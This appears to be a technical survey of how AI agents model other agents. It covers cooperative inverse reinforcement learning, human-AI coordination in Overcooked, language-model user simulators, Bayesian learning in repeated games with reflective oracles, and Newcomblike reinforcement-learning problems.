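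Even so, the amount of computation grows quickly. With $M$ models at each level, an agent at level $l$ has to solve about $M^l$ POMDPs, or 1000 for ten models and three levels. The agent may also fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) uses random samples to reduce the computation needed to track beliefs, but this doesn't reduce the number of policies the agent has to compare.

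### A partner who knows the objective

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the agent is a robot and the other actor is a human it is supposed to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a Markov game in which both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants and never changes. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot has only a prior over it and must learn more from what the human does.

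Games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here $\theta$ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a possible value of $\theta$. In at least one optimal solution, the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

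In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and all values equally likely at first. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples.

- If the human simply makes the two most valuable items, these are two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9.
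- If the human makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the human values both about equally. It makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The human should therefore give up 0.02 to teach the robot something worth 4.1. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for this incentive to teach.

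CIRL's optimal solution requires the human to know $\theta$ exactly, predict how the robot will interpret every action, and follow the matching half of a jointly optimal plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program people to do this. In their tests, which used simulated humans, the robot didn't assume perfect behaviour, and it did best with an intermediate value of a parameter that plays the role of $\beta$. With a very low value, the robot treats behaviour as uninformative, and with a very high one, many objectives lead to the same predicted path, so the robot can't tell them apart. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a faster way to solve CIRL that doesn't require a perfectly rational human.

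### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when agents that expect partners like themselves play with people instead. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. The game had five kitchens, most designed to make coordination difficult.

They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, divided the games into two halves, and trained a model on each half to imitate human play. The first model served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a human in tests. They then compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained with a small population of other AI agents, and one trained with the first imitation model.

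The first two played very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in, and the agent trained with the imitation model beat them. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. The analysis left out 41 games, many because the person wasn't trying to cooperate. With all games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$).

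In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they went round in only one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

Such habits also cause trouble between AI agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports these average scores for a standard learning method, when an agent plays with its usual training partner and when it plays with an agent from a separate training run:

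| Kitchen | Usual partner | Separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |

These partners are equally skilled, so a lack of skill can't explain the gap. They have learned different conventions, as if one player in the matching game always picked Left and the other always picked Right.

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the imitation model helped merely by exposing the agent to more situations, but suggested that self-play across many kitchens might do nearly as well. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) partly support that suggestion in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Without using human data, they trained several agents by self-play on randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with all of them as partners, including unfinished versions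 that still played badly. The new agent scored higher than agents from five other methods when playing with 73 human partners in two kitchens it had never seen. None of the five was Carroll and colleagues' method, so the result doesn't show whether human data would have helped further.

This agent also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it puts its onion in the nearest pot if its partner plays well, but first completes a soup in another pot if its partner is a beginner. This is similar to estimating the partner's $\beta$ during play.

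If an agent's training partners all want the same thing, varying their skill doesn't prepare it for a person who wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes for a soup. An agent trained with a varied population keeps adding onions, and the mixed soup earns no reward.

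### Inferring objectives from a wrong model

An agent with a wrong model of how people choose can also misjudge what they want. Suppose the rival fishes on 73% of days. If the agent assumes $\beta = 1$, it infers that the rival values fishing 1 more than cargo. If $\beta$ is really 3, the difference is only 1/3, though the agent is still right that the rival prefers fishing.

Other errors can make an inferior option look attractive. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. In simulations, the robot's inferences were far worse when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew about the person's irrationality.

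*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in tasks with continuous actions, a robot can infer a person's reward very wrongly even if the person's behaviour differs from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot recorded, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in practice.

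The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to the objective. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding must not make them switch to vanilla. If $\theta^*$ is the true objective and $\hat\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

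The right-hand side contains the divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour reveals the objective more clearly. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness assumption fails, so the guarantee does not always apply.

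Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in a model of these players. As they did, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. The error was bound to be small at the end, when the assumed policy matched the one that produced the behavior, but there was no sign before then that a slightly wrong model caused a large error.

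### Language models in place of people

Researchers now often use a language model to play the human when they test other AI systems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulated customers on 165 customer-service tasks, using the same AI agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

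Most of the simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information at the start and rarely objecting to mistakes. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users are more polite than people and ask more questions. Testing an agent only with such customers assumes, as self-play does in *Overcooked*, that its partner will behave in ways that suit it.

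This is hard to fix with instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator about the differences they had found, some of its habits became more humanlike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either, except within the GPT series.

### What the assumption is worth

The best argument for assuming rationality is that it allows predictions from very little data. Suppose the rival can be in 1000 situations, with two possible actions in each. A model based purely on observation has to estimate 1000 probabilities, and has no data for situations that haven't come up. If the agent knows the rival's payoffs, the Boltzmann model has to estimate only $\beta$. The Boltzmann model can also predict behavior in new circumstances. If the value of carrying cargo rises from 1 to 3, the model with $\beta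 = 1$ predicts that the rival will fish on 27% of days instead of 73%, which no record of past choices could show.

Pure imitation also does badly when data are scarce. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained models to imitate people playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game. With three players, the models scored zero in 70.92% of games. Further training for reward, constrained to stay close to human play, reduced this to 0.27%. The models became much better at the game, though not necessarily more like human players. Carroll and colleagues also had poor imitation models in two of the five kitchens, which they suspect is why their agent did less well there.

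But an agent that knows its partner is rational may still not know which convention the partner follows. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) describes populations whose members have low regret whatever their partner does and cooperate well with each other. Bandyopadhyay (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that knowing only this about a population isn't enough to cooperate with its members at first meeting. In the matching game, everyone in one town might start with Left and everyone in another with Right. They all play sensibly and always match their neighbours, but a visitor who doesn't know which town they are in has only an even chance of matching in the first round.

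The visitor could learn what to do by watching two residents play one round. Bandyopadhyay also proves a general limit on how much observation an agent needs, which is lower than the limit for plain imitation. Assuming rationality therefore reduces the data an agent needs about its partners. The agent usually still needs some data, but in a zero-sum game it can use its maximin policy, which requires none.

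## Universal Bayesian agents and the problem of modelling each other

An agent can also treat other players as part of an unknown environment, without assuming anything about how they reason. It starts with a long list of possible environments and learns from experience which one it is in. It assumes only that the true environment is on the list. This assumption is easy to satisfy for lakes and coins, but much harder to satisfy when the environment contains another agent that learns in the same way.

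### Learning which environment is real

Let $\mathcal M$ be a list of environments, which may be infinite as long as they can be numbered. The agent gives each environment $\nu$ a prior probability $w(\nu) > 0$. To predict the next observation $o$ (which here includes the reward), it averages over the list:

$$\xi(o \mid h,a) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(o\mid h,a).$$

This average is the *Bayesian mixture*. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

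$$w(\nu\mid h\,a\,o) = w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(o\mid h,a)}{\xi(o\mid h,a)}.$$

Suppose that in the matching game the agent considers three possibilities equally likely: the other side tosses a fair coin, always picks Left, or always picks Right. The other side then picks Left five times. The first Left rules out "always Right". A fair coin would produce five Lefts with probability 1/32, so "always Left" now has a probability of 32/33, or 97%, and the mixture predicts another Left with probability 98.5%.

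The predictions improve because the mixture gives every sequence of observations at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true environment $\mu$ gives it. If $\mu$ is deterministic, it gives the actual observations probability 1, so the mixture always gives them probability at least $w(\mu)$. This probability is the product of the probabilities the agent assigned to each observation in turn. If infinitely many of those were below 1 by some fixed margin, the product would shrink to zero, so they must approach 1.

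David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version in 1962, which also covers random environments. It requires that any event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $\xi$, a condition known as *absolute continuity*. Having $\mu$ on the list is enough to ensure this. Then, with probability 1,

$$\sup_A\,\big|\mu(A\mid h_t)-\xi(A\mid h_t)\big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

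where $A$ can be any event in the infinite future. In other words, the agent eventually predicts the future almost as well as someone who knew the true environment all along.

The theorem holds even if the future differs from the past, as Meulemans and colleagues emphasise. The environment needn't be stationary or Markov, and it may contain a rival that learns. But the theorem covers only observations that result from the agent's own policy, so an agent that never takes its boat through the canal may be wrong forever about what would happen there.

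### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies this kind of learning to players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, and follows a policy that maximises their expected discounted payoff given their beliefs about how the others will play. Unlike Harsanyi's players, they don't need a common prior or beliefs about each other's payoffs.

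The theorem's main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the policies the others actually use. (Absolute continuity is enough.) Then, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there almost surely comes a time after which play closely resembles an *$\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium* of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching policy. The proof idea has four steps:

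1. A policy that is a best response to a player's initial beliefs remains a best response to their updated beliefs, after any history they considered possible. The players therefore keep optimising as they learn.
2. Because of the grain of truth, each player's predictions of future play converge to the true probabilities.
3. Each player is now responding optimally to nearly correct predictions of what will happen. But they may still be wrong about what would happen if they did something else. Someone may cooperate forever in the prisoner's dilemma for fear of a punishment that the other player would never carry out.
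4. Such mistakes don't affect what the players do, so one can construct a second set of policies in which they are not mistakes. Wherever play never goes, replace each player's policy with what the others believe about it. The threatened punishment becomes real, play stays almost the same, and the new policies form an approximate equilibrium.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets the condition. The policies cooperate until some round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One of them has no such round and cooperates for as long as the other player does. A player who believes that the other uses one of these policies does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect, which is itself a policy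 in the set. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

But if we add tit-for-tat to the list, the list no longer contains the best response, presumably because it can now be worth cooperating again after a defection to find out whether the other player forgives.

### Nachbar's objection

The theorem is limited as an argument for Nash equilibrium because open-minded players don't automatically have a grain of truth. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a natural sense, each player chooses a policy that the other was certain would not be played.

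The diversity condition is called *neutrality*. It mainly requires that the list of policies doesn't depend on the payoffs, that the same criteria apply to both players, and that the list includes simple variants of each policy, such as the one made by swapping Left and Right. For every policy that randomises, the list must also contain a deterministic policy that uses only actions the random one might take. For example, the policies that a computer program can carry out form a neutral list.

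In the matching game, let $s$ be any deterministic policy on the agent's list. By neutrality, the opponent's list contains the policy that always picks the opposite of what $s$ picks. If the agent can learn to predict every policy on the opponent's list, it can learn to predict this one, and will then expect to earn nothing by following $s$. It could expect 0.5 per round by tossing a coin, so $s$ is not a best response to its beliefs. The same is true of policies that randomise, because a random policy is a best response only if every deterministic policy it might produce is one too.

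A player that can learn every policy on a neutral list therefore has no best response on that list. Nachbar's theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some coordination games at any discount rate. It also covers all other games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as any other, whatever the opponent does), if the players are impatient enough.

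Nachbar's working paper of the same title (1996) shows with a small example how the problem arises. Each player in the matching game starts with a list of three policies the other might follow: tossing a fair coin, "always Left" and "always Right". The agent does best to repeat the opponent's first pick in every later round. This beats an opponent who never changes, and does no worse than anything else against a coin. The opponent, who wants a mismatch, does best to keep playing the opposite of the agent's first pick. Neither of these policies is on the list. If both players follow them, one player wins every round from the second onwards, although in the only equilibrium both would toss coins.

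The obvious repair is to add each player's new policy to the other's list, but this changes the best responses again:

1. The agent can no longer tell after one round whether an opponent who picked Left will always do so or is about to play the opposite of the agent's own first pick. It has to wait for the second round and repeat what the opponent picks there.
2. The opponent has the same difficulty, and now repeats the opposite of the agent's second pick.
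3. These policies aren't on the lists either. If we add them, both players have to wait for the third round, and so on.

After $k$ additions, the agent's best response is to copy the pick from round $k+1$, a policy that is always missing from the opponent's list of what the agent might do. Listing every possible policy would end the regress, but there are uncountably many, and Nachbar points out that no prediction rule works against all of them. For any rule the agent uses, some policy always takes the action to which the rule assigns less probability.

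Fictitious play shows what can go wrong when players' beliefs lack a grain of truth. Nachbar describes it as the behaviour of an impatient Bayesian who assumes that the other player draws each action independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. In Shapley's game this assumption is false for both players, whose actions keep cycling in a pattern that any outsider would notice.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't prove that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger negative result: in some very simple games where players are uncertain about payoffs, they almost never learn to predict each other or come close to equilibrium. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the 1997 theorem. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated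 Games*, argues that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not everything on the list. Under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games. Matching pennies is harder, because any predictable policy loses.

### AIXI

Outside game theory, Marcus Hutter extended the list of possible environments almost as far as it can go. His *AIXI*, first proposed in 2000, is a Bayesian agent whose list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. Aslanides calls it a model of a maximally intelligent agent.

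Strictly speaking, the list $\mathcal M$ contains all *lower semicomputable* environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program's estimates rise towards the right value, but it may be impossible to tell how close they are. An environment's probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing an observation.

AIXI gives each environment the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then chooses

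$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_{t+1}}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+2}}\cdots\max_{a_{m-1}}\sum_{o_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{m}\gamma^{\,k-t-1}r_k\Big]\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(o_1\ldots o_m\mid a_0\ldots a_{m-1}),$$

where $m$ is a planning horizon that goes to infinity. The last sum is the mixture's probability for a complete sequence of observations. Since the sequence includes the past, environments that predicted the past badly count for little. The square brackets contain the discounted rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the horizon, averaging over what the environment may do and choosing the best action at each step.

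The weights also limit how often AIXI can be wrong. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and its shortest program has 1,000 bits. The mixture then always gives the full sequence of actual observations a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. Each observation that AIXI gave a chance of one half or less at least halves this probability, so AIXI can encounter at most 1,000 such observations, however long it runs.

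No computer can run AIXI. A program can approximate the mixture from below by running more environments for longer, so the mixture is on the list of environments. But AIXI must also determine which action has the higher value, and it can't do so from estimates that keep rising, because the action with the lower estimate may still overtake the other.

A cleverer algorithm could not solve this problem in general either. Suppose an agent knows the rules of the matching game and considers every computable opponent possible. If a computer could work out the agent's best response, a computable opponent could run the same calculation and pick the opposite. Nachbar's argument then leads to the same contradiction, so no computer can work out that best response.

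AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable. When two AIXI agents meet, neither has the other among its hypotheses, so the convergence theorem applies to neither. Leike and colleagues note that this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

Stronger machines don't solve this either. Suppose both agents had a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that each agent could then predict ordinary programs but still not, in general, the other agent, because that agent also has an oracle.

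### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a different kind of oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question concerns a program $M$ that outputs 0 or 1 and a number $p$. Roughly, it asks whether the probability that $M$ outputs 1 is greater than $p$. An oracle $O$ is *reflective* if

$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad\qquad P(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

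If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This exception prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would be wrong, and so would a definite no. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so both answers are allowed.

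Suppose two programs play the matching game and know each other's code. If each ran the other to predict its move, both would run forever. Instead, each asks the oracle which action will earn it more. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent picks Left, and $r$ the probability that the opponent does. The agent wants a match, so its question amounts to whether $r$ is above one half, and it picks Left if the answer is yes. The opponent picks Left if the oracle indicates that $q$ is below one half.

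- If $q$ were above one half, the opponent would always pick Right. Then $r$ would be 0, the agent would always pick Right too, and $q$ would be 0.
- If $q$ were below one half, the opponent would always pick Left. Then $r$ would be 1, and so would $q$.
- So $q$ must be exactly one half. That is possible only if the agent's question has no definite answer, which means that $r$ is one half as well.

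Each player chooses as if by tossing a fair coin, as in the Nash equilibrium, though neither set out to randomise and all the randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that players who choose their actions in this way play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions reflectively.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle. In a game where both players want their choices to match, one oracle makes both pick Left, another makes both pick Right, and a third makes each toss a coin. The players coordinate only because they share an oracle, which serves as a convention.

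### Solving the grain of truth problem

Leike and colleagues used these oracles to build a large list of environments that contains its own best responses. The construction has three parts:

1. List every program that can consult a fixed reflective oracle, and treat each as an environment. Some programs never produce an output, but the oracle still gives definite or random answers about them, and these answers fill in the missing probabilities.
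2. A program with the oracle can calculate the Bayesian mixture over this list, so the mixture is itself on the list.
3. To act optimally in any environment on the list, a program asks the oracle which action has the higher value. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is fine. The best response therefore also needs only a program with the oracle.

This ends the regress because the list of environments includes every computable environment and also environments with other Bayesian agents of equal power. When one player's optimal policy becomes part of the other's environment, that environment is already on the list.

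A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe a matching game in which the agent keeps repeating Left, Left, Right, while the opponent always picks Left. The agent wins two thirds of the rounds and the opponent one third. Either could win every round by switching, but neither ever tries, because each starts with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever. Aslanides also lists insufficient exploration and poor performance under some priors among AIXI's known flaws.

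Leike and colleagues therefore turned to *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over a long stretch, and then picks again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a stretch that covers 99% of the discounted future lasts 44 steps. This makes the agent explore enough to overcome a bad prior. If all agents do this in any computable game, the probability that a given agent is playing within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents.

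That result concerns Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players maximise expected payoff. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper, which has two authors in common with theirs, had not correctly formulated or proved a solution to the original problem. To solve it, they construct a single policy that is itself on the list and gives every policy on the list at least some fixed fraction of its own probability. A player who uses this policy as a model of each opponent has a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, in any computable repeated game with known rules, such players almost surely come to play close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The players don't have to know that the others are Bayesians too, which the 2016 paper had treated as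 necessary.

The result doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the list isn't neutral. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that in round $t$ queries the oracle for the $t$-th program's action and does the opposite. Neutrality would require the list to include a deterministic policy that uses only actions this policy might take. But every deterministic policy on the list has some number $t$, and in round $t$ the policy they describe is certain to act differently, so the list includes no such deterministic policy.

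Foster and Young's argument fails for another reason. They shift the payoffs by small random amounts, so two actions almost never have exactly equal value and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues consider only computable payoffs, which rules out arbitrary shifts, and the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the two values are exactly equal, as the solution to matching pennies requires.

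### What remains uncomputable

No program can replace a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's answer about that program's own output, instead of querying the oracle, and output the opposite. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. At stage $k$, their program assigns provisional answers to the first $k$ questions. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether their outputs contradict the answers. If they do, it goes back and tries different answers. It makes only finitely many substantial revisions to each answer, so every answer eventually settles.

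The policies that use the oracle are then limit-computable too. Leike and colleagues contrast this with the lower semicomputable environments on AIXI's list, for which optimal policies are not limit-computable in general. Their proof covers only oracles that deal in zeros and ones, and Wyeth and colleagues extend it to any finite set of actions and observations. But while the computation runs, no one can tell how close its current guess is to the final answer. The theorems also give no bound on how long the players take to reach equilibrium.

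The players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind. If the players had different oracles, one might expect both to pick Left while the other expected both to pick Right, and they would never match even though each reasoned perfectly. Some later theories keep the oracle but have agents predict their own actions too, while infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that the true environment be among the agent's hypotheses.

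## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Reflective oracles let players predict each other perfectly. But even an imperfect prediction can change the decision problem an agent faces, by letting the environment respond to the agent's policy before the agent acts.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one containing \$1,000 and an opaque one containing either \$1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

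The physicist William Newcomb thought of this problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party. Nozick found that people divided almost evenly between the two choices, while readers of the columnist Martin Gardner preferred one box by 5 to 2.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the contents of the opaque box can no longer change, so taking both brings \$1,000 more whatever is in it. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so usually leave with \$1 million, while people who take both usually leave with \$1,000.

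These arguments correspond to two theories of rational choice. *Evidential decision theory* weighs each possible state of the world $S$ by its probability given that the agent performs act $A$. *Causal decision theory* weighs it by the probability of $A > S$, which stands for "if the agent performed $A$, $S$ would hold":

$$\text{evidential: } \sum_S P(S \mid A)\,u(A,S), \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_S P(A > S)\,u(A,S).$$

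Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking one box is then worth $0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$ dollars by the evidential formula, and taking both is worth $0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$. This formula favors one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The causal formula uses the same probability of the million for both acts, because the choice can't affect a prediction already made. Taking both boxes is therefore worth \$1,000 more by the causal formula, however reliable the predictor is. The same conflict arises in a prisoner's dilemma between two players who think alike.

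According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the usual objection to the theory is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem do better. The theory's defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also accept that a rational person would prepare for the predictor by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking one box is irrational once the prediction has been made.

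Ellery Eells argued that the evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. In his view, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, so an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. Critics answer that some agents don't know themselves that well, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too.

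### Rewards that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, a disposition to take one box is a policy, and taking it is an action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, make this distinction part of the environment. Their *Newcomblike decision process*, or NDP, is an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards also depend on the policy $\pi$:

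$$T(s' \mid s, a, \pi), \qquad\qquad R(s, a, s', \pi).$$

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes one box. The opaque box then contains 10 with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box contains 5. On average, taking one box earns $10p$ and taking both earns $5 + 10p$, so the policy earns

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5+10p) = 5 + 5p.$$

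| Probability of taking one box | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the more often the agent takes both, the less its policy earns, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

The Bellman equation fails for this policy. With one state and no future rewards, the equation would set the state's value to the reward of the best action. When $p = 1$, the best action is to take both boxes, which earns 15, but the optimal policy earns only 10. The agent can earn 15 only by taking both boxes when the predictor was certain it would take one. If the agent changes its policy to collect the 15, the prediction also changes and the agent earns 5. The last step in deriving the Bellman equation fails here because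 it requires an indifferent environment.

Whether the problem is an ordinary MDP depends on what the predictor responds to. It is one if the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, because the reward then depends only on the action. Q-learning would then learn that taking one box earns \$900,000 on average and taking both earns \$101,000. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, since a program can behave almost randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

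### Ratifiable policies

Q-learning and similar methods estimate the values of actions, not of policies. Suppose such an agent starts the NDP with $p = 0.9$. It earns 9 on average when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it starts to take both more often. When $p$ has fallen to 0.1, the averages are 1 and 6, so taking both still looks better by 5. The agent ends up always taking both and earns 5 per round, half of what it could have earned.

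Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the true expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. A policy is *ratifiable* if it uses only actions that are best given that policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a \mid s) = \max_b\, q_\pi(b \mid s).$$

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem, as Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is always to take both boxes.

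Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. They assume that, in the limit, the learner takes only the actions with the highest estimated values, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. If the learner converged to a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, it would eventually estimate that action's value as lower than a better action's. Its probability of taking the inferior action would then approach zero, so it could not have converged to that policy. Q-learning satisfies the assumptions if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent never stops exploring, and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

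A ratifiable policy always exists in such continuous environments. The proof matches each policy with every policy that uses only actions that are best under the first. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used in 1950, then implies that at least one policy is matched with itself.

There may be no ratifiable policy if the environment's response to the policy is not continuous. In the matching game, the opponent who knows the agent's probability $q$ of picking Left switches actions abruptly when $q$ passes one half. If this opponent picks Left when $q$ is exactly one half, every value of $q$ gives some probability to an inferior action. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic, because an environment that estimates the agent's probabilities by repeatedly sampling its choices will respond smoothly.

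Some ratifiable policies are much better than others. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent with the same policy, and each gets 2 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and nothing otherwise. Always picking A, always picking B, and picking A a third of the time are all ratifiable, and they earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average.

In other problems, every ratifiable policy does far worse than the best policy. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions in which the first always earns 1 more than the second, but both rewards fall by $100(p - 1/2)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the first action. The best policy has $p = 0.505$ and earns about 0.5 on average, while the only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and earns −24.

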